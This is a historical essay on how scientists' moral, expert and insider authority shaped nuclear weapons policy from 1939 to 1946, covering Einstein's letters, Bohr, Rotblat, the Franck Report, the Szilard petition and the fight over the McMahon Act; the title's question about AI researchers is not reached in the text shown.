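# Scientists' moral authority in nuclear arms control, and whether AI researchers can play a similar part

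## What moral authority is and how it can reach policy

Arms control is the practice of agreeing limits on the making, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Scientists have campaigned for such limits on nuclear weapons since 1945, and many of the campaigners had helped to build the first ones. Since 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also issued warnings, at first mainly about weapons that select and kill targets without a human decision, and later about the most capable AI systems in general. Both histories raise the question of whether warnings about a dangerous technology change policy because they come from the people who build it.

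It is hard to tell whether scientists' moral authority changed a policy, because a government may act on their warning for other reasons. It may find the argument convincing no matter who makes it, it may have wanted to act anyway, or it may fear an angry public. In each of these cases the scientists get the policy they asked for, but not because of who they are.

A fission bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction in which heavy atoms, of uranium or plutonium, split and release neutrons that split more atoms. The United States built the first such bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme with British participation whose design laboratory was at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and remained the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. A fusion bomb (also called a "thermonuclear"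 or "hydrogen" bomb) uses a fission explosion to force light hydrogen atoms together, and can be about a thousand times as powerful. A security clearance is a government's permission to see secret information. Officials grant it after looking into a person's background, and they can take it away.

### Three kinds of authority

Moral authority is the power to get a hearing because others think one speaks from conscience and responsibility rather than from office or self-interest. In *Moral Power*, Mehta and Winship divide a very similar concept into three parts and argue that a speaker needs all of them. The audience must believe that the speaker means well and is capable of judging the case, which often takes technical knowledge. It must also accept the speaker as a member of the community that the question belongs to. They say moral philosophers tend to have the good intentions and the capability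 but lack the membership on most political questions, and so have little influence.

Moral authority depends on perception, so the same person can carry great weight with one audience and none with another. It is also easy to lose. *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (2018) argues that others give priority to your arguments only while your conduct meets their moral expectations. The essay is about states, but the point applies to any holder of moral authority, including scientists.

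Joseph Rotblat is about as pure a case of moral authority as the nuclear record offers. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recounts that Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British contingent, left in 1944 after US intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to von Hippel. When Rotblat later campaigned against nuclear weapons, he could say that he had walked out, which many colleagues who knew as much physics could not.

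Expert authority is the power to be believed on a technical matter because others think one understands it. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could use decoys and other countermeasures to confuse or blind the radars in the missile defences that the United States was planning. To believe the article, a member of Congress had to think that Garwin and Bethe understood radar, but did not have to think they were good men.

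Insider access is influence through an advisory post, a security clearance or personal contact with decision-makers, but it does not guarantee that they will follow a scientist's advice. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet thermonuclear weapons, had such access in 1961, when he told the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in person that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. By Sakharov's recollection, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

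In practice the three kinds overlap. Garwin and Bethe were senior government advisers as well as experts. The activists of the late 1940s went further and denied that anyone could separate the technical from the political. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) shows them claiming expert authority over all nuclear matters, including the politics, while their critics kept asking them to stick to established fact. The critics were partly right, because knowing how a bomb works does not tell you whether a rival will keep a treaty. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says the political counsel of scientists "cannot be considered Olympian", because outside the laboratory they think with passion like everybody else. But technical and political questions were harder to separate than the critics wanted, since much policy depended on technical estimates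 such as how soon another country could build a bomb.

The word "authority" is also disputed. Pinto (2013), reviewing a book on global governance, suggests that expertise and principle are sources of influence rather than authority, and that they have much less reach than the authority of states. That is fair, since no physicist could order a government to do anything. Here "authority" means only a claim on people's attention and belief.

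### Where the physicists' standing came from

The historian Daniel Kevles told a meeting that the Los Alamos generation became "a new power group in American society" after Hiroshima (Popkin, 2017). The most obvious reason is that the bomb had worked in public, so nobody had to take the physicists' word for their theory any more.

Secrecy also helped the scientists gain moral authority. The work had been hidden from the public and, as Gwynne notes in *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality*, from all but a few policymakers, so in August 1945 the people who had built the bomb were almost the only ones who had had time to think about it. In *The Franck Report*, a June 1945 memorandum from the project's Chicago laboratory, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. Their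 claim to be heard rested on this early knowledge, and they said in the same paragraph that they did not presume to speak authoritatively on national and international policy.

A claim of that sort weakens as other people learn the same facts, and the government began informing them within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, when it released an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth wrote in the introduction, reproduced in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), that citizens are responsible for the nation's policy and can carry out that responsibility wisely only if they are informed.

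Smyth's history also helped decide who became famous. According to Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023), it described the physics and the physicists in detail and played down the chemists, engineers and metallurgists, while the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence featured J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and other physicists prominently in his articles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the atomic bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2025) traces Oppenheimer's fame back to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who first issued a statement pointing to him as the bomb's inventor. The article treats this as propaganda to sugarcoat the weapon. That motive is harder to establish than the publicity itself, but whatever the motive, some of the standing that physicists later used against government policy came from the government's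 own press work.

The belief that the atomic bomb's makers bore a special responsibility is unusual. Physics Today points out that people do not normally blame weapons designers. People argue about the generals and politicians who ordered the firebombing of Dresden or Tokyo, but hardly anyone remembers who developed the firebomb. According to the article, the public saw scientists as morally upright, especially in the trusting years after the war, and found it jarring that they had made such a weapon. The physicists spoke eloquently of their unease, which fitted what the public expected of them.

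Many of the scientists held this belief about themselves too. Franck and colleagues wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but no longer could, because the dangers were so much greater. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that "the physicists have known sin". Drueding sets this beside his 1965 explanation that he had meant the sin of pride, of "thinking we knew what was good for man". The two remarks are uncomfortable to read together, because the sense of responsibility that gave the physicists a moral claim was close to the presumption that their critics disliked.

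### Five routes from scientist to policy

Standing changes nothing until someone uses it, and the scientists found five main ways of doing so.

Private counsel is the oldest of these routes to policy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried it in 1944, when admirers got him meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill. It can influence a decision before the public knows there is one to make, but it fails completely if the listener says no, because nobody else has heard the argument.

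Scientists who lack access to officials can warn the public instead. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists on a petition to end nuclear testing in the atmosphere. This approach depends on newspapers and on voters who care. It also tends to attract different people than advising officials does. When the atomic scientists opened a Washington office in the autumn of 1945, only six of the twenty-three delegates were thirty-five or older. Drueding notes that the laboratory leaders with advisory posts, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who could already influence the government directly, stayed out of the movement.

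People who refuse to work on a project can put pressure on a government in two ways. If enough of them leave, or if they can't be replaced, the work slows down. If only one person leaves, the departure is a signal, and its effect depends on who notices. Rotblat's departure was of the second kind. The bomb went ahead on schedule without him, and any effect his refusal had came later, through the standing it gave him.

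Scientists can also influence policy through technical work that makes an agreement possible. States rarely give up weapons on trust, so they want verification, the technical means of checking that the other side complies. The State Department physicist James Timbie spent his career on such work. In a lecture that Popkin reported, he described developing, with his colleagues, the mechanisms needed to enforce the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. "The science has to be right," he said, and the documents have to be acceptable to governments. This route depends on expert authority and insider access, and hardly at all on moral standing, which is one reason Timbie is much less well known to the public than Oppenheimer.

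The last route is unofficial dialogue, or Track II, in which experts from rival states talk without formally representing their governments. Scientists who talk off the record can try out an idea that neither government could propose without seeming to concede something. The best-known forum is the Pugwash Conferences, which first met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 and had Rotblat as their first secretary general. Von Hippel credits the Pugwash working groups with developing the technical bases for nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional arms agreements through the 1980s.

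A scientist cannot always combine these routes. Drueding found that from 1947, people who had been active in the atomic scientists' movement or other left-wing causes began to have trouble getting the clearances their work required. Giving a public warning could therefore end a scientist's chances of giving private counsel, so scientists who valued that role had a reason not to speak out.

### Experts as a community

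Political scientists have a concept for the way groups of experts move governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. The members share four things:

- principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
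- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- notions of validity, meaning criteria for weighing evidence in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of problems at which they direct their competence, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Haas argues that experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. A crisis or a failed policy leaves officials unsure what their country's interests are, so they turn to people who can interpret the problem. If the experts then win posts inside ministries and international bodies, their views can outlast the crisis. But Haas writes that the international distribution of power still strongly conditions how far states follow these networks of experts.

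An epistemic community must share values and causal beliefs, as well as the standards of evidence and set of problems that any profession may share. By that definition, physicists as a whole never were one. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises a 1962 book in which the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted them into three schools, whose members could all do the same calculations. One school wanted international control of atomic energy. Another accepted that the United States needed bombs to contain the Soviet Union but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. The third thought the arms race unavoidable until the political conflict behind it was settled. The concept fits smaller groups better, such as the American arms control experts whom the political scientist Emanuel Adler studied. *Activism by the AI Community*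 (Belfield, 2020) applies it to AI researchers.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reports that other scholars found epistemic communities more persuasive when they can reach top decision-makers, when they shape the terms of the debate early, when respected quantitative data exist, and when their rivals are less united. Cross hypothesizes that internal cohesion matters most, because experts who all say the same thing sound as though they have reasoned their way to a consensus. The critics she reviews think the literature exaggerates these groups' influence. They say that scholars assume experts have access to decision-makers, and that the experts may be serving their careers or their countries. Some add that experts win only as part of a political coalition, which would mean that they win by bargaining like everyone else rather than by persuading people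 with their knowledge.

Cross also argues that an epistemic community's policy goals must derive from its expert knowledge, or it loses authority with the officials it hopes to persuade. A scientist who argues from conscience may therefore lose authority with officials even while gaining it with the public.

### How to test influence

A warning followed by a law does not show that the warning caused the law. Haas calls the research needed to show influence "straightforward but painstaking". For the cases in this history, it means establishing what the government decided, what it would probably have decided without the warning, which scientists had access to the people deciding and when, and what other pressures favored the same decision.

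Pauling's petition of 1957 preceded the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but other events may also explain the treaty. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for his part. However, fallout from an American test had already caused a worldwide furore in 1954, when it contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in 1962. Sakharov had direct access to Khrushchev in 1961 and was brushed off, yet Khrushchev signed the treaty two years later. The crisis is the most obvious explanation for the change. Scientists may still have supplied the reason why the two leaders, once they wanted an agreement, settled on one about fallout. Showing this would take evidence about what the negotiators would have signed if nobody had campaigned.

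von Hippel concludes from cases like this that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy when the public was interested. It is a plausible reading and a modest one. He also picked the cases, and he played a part in one of them, the effort of the 1980s to verify a halt in Soviet testing. Haas recommends a check on this kind of selection: compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and look at policy before and after their activity as well as during it. Nuclear history allows only a little of that. Few states have built the bomb, and only one of them had it first.

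## Private appeals before Hiroshima, 1939 to 1945

### Einstein's two letters

The physicists began by asking the American government to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously. German chemists had discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. Few people in Washington knew Szilard, so he enlisted Albert Einstein to help him warn the government.

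On 2 August 1939, Einstein warned Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible (*Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, 1939). He asked the president to keep in touch with the physicists working on the problem, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter in person on 11 October, after the outbreak of war in Europe had delayed him.

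Szilard drafted the letter, but Einstein was deeply involved in writing it and in deciding how to get it to the president, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. Isaacson also found that Einstein knew little about the nuclear physics behind the bomb. His fame, more than any expertise in the subject, therefore got the letter a hearing.

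It is less clear how much the letter sped up the bomb. The National Archives' note on the letter credits it with launching what became the Manhattan Project. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Roosevelt responded by setting up a "Uranium Committee" and providing $6,000. The full industrial effort began two years later, on the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The letter got the government interested, but something else must explain the later expansion. Einstein still came to regret the letter, and said he would never have "lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

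In March 1945 Szilard tried the same route again, this time to urge caution. He had written a memorandum arguing that the bomb might leave the United States less safe, because an enemy could smuggle a few bombs into its cities in peacetime and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), the letter lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on 12 April. Szilard then tried to see the new president, Harry Truman, but got an appointment with James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe.

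Nobody can know how Roosevelt would have responded to the second letter, but Szilard now wanted far more than Einstein had asked for in 1939. The first request cost $6,000 and gave the United States a possible advantage over Germany, while the second would have meant bargaining over an advantage that the government had spent years building.

### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned on a visit to Los Alamos how far the Americans had got. He soon began to consider what would happen once the Soviet Union had the bomb too. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, which von Hippel quotes, he argued that only a universal agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. It would require states to be open about their industry and even their military preparations, which he thought none would accept without a guarantee of common security. He therefore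 wanted the Western leaders to raise the matter with Stalin while they were still allies, and suggested that scientists who knew colleagues abroad could make the first unofficial contact.

Bohr met Churchill in the spring of 1944, and the meeting went badly. Bohr (1944), in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, wrote on 22 May that he feared he had given the wrong impression. He was extremely deferential, telling Churchill that responsibility rested "with the statesmen alone" and that scientists could only supply technical information. He hinted that the project had taken less effort than expected, which bore on the chance of a future competition. But he never mentioned the Soviet Union, and a reader who had missed his point in conversation would not have found it in the letter.

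Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic when he met Bohr late that summer, at a meeting arranged by Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. But in September he met Churchill at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, and the two signed a short memorandum on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, on the educational website Atomic Archive, reproduces its three clauses. In the first, they refused to tell the world about the project with a view to international control, and agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan. In the second, they agreed to continue British and American collaboration after the war. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

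Roosevelt was also worried about Bohr. On 22 September he asked Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, how far Bohr could be trusted and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, vouched for Bohr's importance. But Bush believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and have Britain and America control it after the war, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Roosevelt had already signed the Hyde Park aide-mémoire with Churchill when Bush and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed the next day that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944).

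Poor advocacy alone probably does not explain Bohr's failure, because a similar case from insiders also left the policy unchanged. On 30 September Bush and James Conant, two of the best-connected science administrators in the country, sent Stimson, the Secretary of War, their own plainly worded memorandum on the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reports that some historians trace the memorandum to the two men's alarm at Roosevelt's belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly.

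Von Hippel thinks events proved Bohr right, since Stalin gave his bomb programme top priority after Hiroshima. Bohr certainly foresaw the arms race, but it is harder to say whether telling Stalin about the bomb, as he proposed, would have stopped it. Stalin had started his programme in 1943 because of intelligence about the British and American work, so telling him would have revealed little, but he might have continued the programme anyway.

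When Einstein heard of Bohr's failure, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists in the main countries. Bohr refused because doing so would have broken wartime security rules.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat had shown by experiment in Poland that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, and he helped to start the British bomb programme because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. By his account, Groves told a dinner party at Los Alamos that the project's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. With no German bomb to beat, Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, and he went home to Britain and took up the medical uses of radiation.

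Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, and they stayed. In an interview near the end of his life, which Byers cites, the physicist Richard Feynman said that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Rotblat's departure could not work as a protest, because hardly anyone outside the project knew that the project existed.

### The Franck Report

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely finished its part of the work, so its scientists had time to think about the bomb's implications. The army ordered them to discuss these only in twos and threes. According to Byers, they got round this by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where the people "waiting" could talk. James Franck, one of the senior scientists, was a German refugee and Nobel laureate who had worked on poison gas in the First World War. In an April memorandum, quoted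 by the science writer Garisto, he warned that secrecy rules would become "intolerable" if they brought a scientist's conscience into conflict with his oath.

Franck's committee of seven finished its report on 11 June. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, had already agreed on 1 June, at Byrnes's urging, that the United States should use the weapon against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed his staff on 2 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he told them of this conclusion, but Byers doubts that he did.

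The Franck Report started from the claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists already knew the basic facts, the French could catch up, and the Russians had understood the implications by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. The United States could not prevent this by cornering the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union very probably had some. A bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first and could hide bombs in American cities beforehand.

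The committee therefore expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed its weapon. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Apart from a treaty, the only defence the committee could think of was to scatter the country's industry and big-city population so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

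The Franck Report called for a treaty backed by inspectors, who would either ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined. It argued that all the powers would want such a treaty and that only mistrust stood in the way. Bombing Japan without warning would add to that mistrust, because other countries would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted to abolish a weapon it had built in secret and used that way. The report proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

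The Franck Report also addressed people who thought a treaty hopeless. If a race was coming anyway, Franck and his colleagues argued, the United States should put off even a demonstration of the bomb, because rivals who were unsure that it worked would join the race more slowly. This gave officials who dismissed international control a reason not to bomb Hiroshima. The report conceded that delay might do more harm than good if the public would not support further work without a demonstration.

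The committee's timetable held up well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Its prediction about American opinion was less accurate. The committee doubted that Americans who understood the bomb's effects would support being the first to use so indiscriminate a weapon. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) reports that more than 80 per cent approved in polls taken in the days after Hiroshima. Those Americans had barely had time to learn the effects, so the polls do not quite refute the committee's prediction.

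Compton forwarded the Franck report to Stimson with a note complaining that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save. The report did mention those lives, but argued that the loss of trust might outweigh them. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's influence; Burr thinks Compton had doubts about it but says he urged Stimson to study it. Stimson may never have seen it. Franck went to Washington, where officials told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. The public did not see the report until May 1946. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) calls it "the seminal document on nuclear arms control".

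### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. According to von Hippel, the panel had to say whether any demonstration would be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. The question did not cover Franck's main concern, what the Soviet Union would conclude.

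Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, and sided with those who thought prompt use would save American lives and improve international prospects. But they wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation.

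The panel ended by disclaiming any "special competence" in political, social or military problems, which reads strangely after it had recommended bombing Japan. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer before giving political advice, but Stimson's committee had asked for the panel's advice and not for the Franck committee's. The panel was also less united than its paper suggests, since Compton later wrote that Lawrence had been reluctant and had needed persuading.

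On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the bomb should be used as soon as possible. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming conference of Allied leaders in Potsdam. This was the closest any of the scientists' proposals came to adoption, though telling Stalin a few weeks before an attack fell far short of the negotiation Bohr had in mind.

### The petition and the poll

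Szilard had signed the Franck Report, but in July he dropped the strategic argument and made a moral one. On 3 July, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule out the use of atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed. In a letter to colleagues at other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he admitted that the chance of changing anything might be small, but he wanted their opposition on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

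He was a little too optimistic about that. On the day Szilard wrote it, Groves asked Cherwell what Szilard had told him at a 1943 meeting (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). If Szilard had revealed a secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell answered that Szilard "had rather a bee in his bonnet" about international affairs, but that his security had been good "to the point of brusqueness".

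Szilard softened the text to win more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the signers accepted that the bomb might be used if the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed, from research assistants to the physicist Eugene Wigner (some accounts give a slightly lower total). The change brought in about ten more names but made the petition much weaker. The Allies publicly demanded Japan's surrender from Potsdam later that month, so Truman could have read the petition and felt he had already done most of what it asked.

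Meanwhile Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the laboratory. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he covered.

| Preferred course | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
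| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11 |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, somebody concluded from these figures that 87 per cent favoured some sort of military use. That number is the sum of the first three rows, which include people who wanted to invite the Japanese to watch a test first. It would be just as fair to say that 85 per cent rejected the course closest to what the government did. The most popular option was also badly worded. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean a bomb over an empty bay or on a naval base full of sailors, and the ballots do not show which the voters had in mind.

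Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Groves kept the petition and the poll until 1 August, then had both filed away. Truman, who was at Potsdam by then, never saw either. Even prompt delivery would have left him about a week before the army finalised its strike order on 25 July.

### Why the appeals failed

The committee overseeing the project had discussed bombing a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. In March 1945 an official asked Groves whether anyone was reluctant to use the weapon. Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would make a "complete mess" of things, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* quotes Groves's later remark that writers imagine the president ordered the attack in a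 formal paper, and that "that is not the way it was done". The historian Robert Norris calls Truman's part a decision not to override existing plans. Others, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, insist that he made a real choice. If Norris is nearer the truth, hardly anyone was deciding whether to use the bomb when the scientists tried to influence that decision.

The scientists' appeals might have failed even with better access to decision-makers. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and argued on 27 June for giving Japan a preliminary warning, but he was no more successful than Franck.

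Sherwin, whom Burr cites, observes that Franck's committee and Truman's circle both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviet Union. Franck warned that the shock would destroy trust. His warning was close to an argument for using the bomb in the eyes of Byrnes, who thought the shock would be useful, and Stimson, who hoped that the bomb would be the "master card" of American diplomacy.

Franck and Szilard also could not speak for physicists in general. Garisto notes that most atomic scientists at first supported the bombings, and an official who wanted scientific backing for using the bomb immediately could cite four of the project's most distinguished scientists.

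Secrecy kept the critics from reaching the public and, in part, one another. Younger scientists at Chicago did not know at first that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions, and the army cut off telephone calls between Chicago and Los Alamos. Secrecy may also have kept Truman from understanding what he was approving. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, thinks this was an honest mistake. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, Truman needed somebody to tell him plainly what the bomb would do to a city. Franck and his colleagues had described it plainly in June, calling the bomb a method of "wholesale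 destruction of civilian life".

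## The campaign for international control, 1945 to 1948

### The laboratories organise

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, but for two months they mostly kept quiet. Groves, through the War Department, had told them to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". Associations had formed at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The scientists broke their silence over the May–Johnson bill in Congress, which dealt with the control of atomic energy inside the United States. The War Department released the bill on 3 October 1945, and by the end of the month people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon took in scientists from outside the project and became the Federation of American Scientists.

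According to Drueding, the members agreed on only a few points. Like Franck's committee, they thought there was no atomic secret to keep. They also thought that only international control, meaning an international body that owned or supervised all dangerous nuclear work, could prevent an arms race. Some wanted a world government as well.

The Chicago association started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 1945 to argue this case. The following year the Federation put together a short book, *One World or None*. In its introduction Arthur Compton, who had helped to defeat the Franck Report, wrote that people had to choose between reorganising society on a world basis so that wars could not recur and keeping to national self-defence, which would end in catastrophe. The book explained the physics of fission to lay readers. In one chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected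 the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same kind of bomb would do to New York.

The Federation also joined civic organisations in a National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent speakers and leaflets to churches, trade unions and the League of Women Voters. The committee had sold 30,000 copies of one leaflet by June 1946. At a summer conference, 300 young Congregationalists acted out the Senate's hearings on atomic energy.

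The scientists believed that people who understood the facts would come to share their political conclusions. Polls gave some reason to doubt this. In September 1945, about 90 per cent of Americans thought that other countries would soon have the bomb whatever the United States did, but about 70 per cent still did not want to share the secret (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Most of the public already accepted the movement's main factual claim but had drawn a different conclusion from it. People also supported the movement's aim more than the means of achieving it. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the United Nations Security Council.

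### The May–Johnson bill and Oppenheimer's visit to Truman

The May–Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, either of whom could be a serving military officer. The commission could have taken custody of ores, plants and patents, and would have had full power over fission research. Anyone who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison, or thirty for passing on information intending to harm the United States.

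The scientists were most alarmed that the drafters had made no allowance for a future international agreement and had hardly considered peaceful uses. Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the machinery while some people thought it was for building power plants and others thought it was for bombing Russia first.

The project's most famous scientists supported the bill. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for publication that endorsed it as the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton refused to sign because he disliked the security rules. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken, and guessed that they had never seen the text. He may have been nearly right, since within days Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, except that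 "you could do almost anything" under it. He still wanted Congress to pass it quickly, so that physicists could get back to work and diplomats would have something to build on.

Scientists at Los Alamos trusted Oppenheimer for longer than those at the other laboratories did. Drueding traces this to the war years, when Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists be free to discuss their work with one another, while strict compartmentalization limited such discussion at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

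On 25 October, during the fight over the bill, Oppenheimer met Truman. Their exact words are uncertain. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the story to a memo that Truman sent some months later to Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. In it, Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the visit wringing his hands and saying that they had blood on them. When he wrote the memo, Truman was irritated by a letter in which Oppenheimer questioned the wisdom of testing atomic bombs on ships while the government was proposing to abolish such weapons. Acheson, who said he had been in the room, later gave a fuller version in which Truman told him afterwards, "He didn't set that bomb off. I did."

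Oppenheimer's guilt helped give him moral authority with the public but weakened it with Truman. If Acheson remembered correctly, Truman thought that the responsibility was his own and that Oppenheimer had no business claiming it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this bad impression limited Oppenheimer's role in the 1946 policy to drafting one report. That seems a little strong, since he also advised the American delegation at the United Nations that summer. Truman still supported the scientists' main goal after the meeting, and on 15 November he joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for international control.

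### The McMahon Act

The movement's letters, telegrams and visits to Congress had an effect within weeks. The House committee had closed its hearings on the May–Johnson bill after a single day, but reopened them for another, largely because of the scientists' protests. In November the Truman administration began to withdraw its support, and by December Senate opposition was strong enough to keep the bill from coming up for discussion.

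Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, then introduced a bill much closer to what the scientists wanted. It provided for a full-time civilian commission, which alone could produce and distribute fissionable material. Any later international agreement would override the law, and the penalties for leaks would be no harsher than those already in the Espionage Act.

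The scientists had support from powerful officials. Truman publicly backed a civilian commission on 31 January 1946, and even the Secretary of War testified in favour, though without much enthusiasm. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later progress was due to the scientists. Their influence is clearest at the start, when the May–Johnson bill might have passed before anyone else had organised against it.

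On 16 February, news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people for passing information, some of it about the bomb, to the Soviet Union. Letters to Congress supporting the McMahon bill nearly stopped. Groves blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks. He may also have been the confidential source for some of the press stories about the spies, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the leak could have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. They add that Truman stopped supporting civilian control once public opinion had turned.

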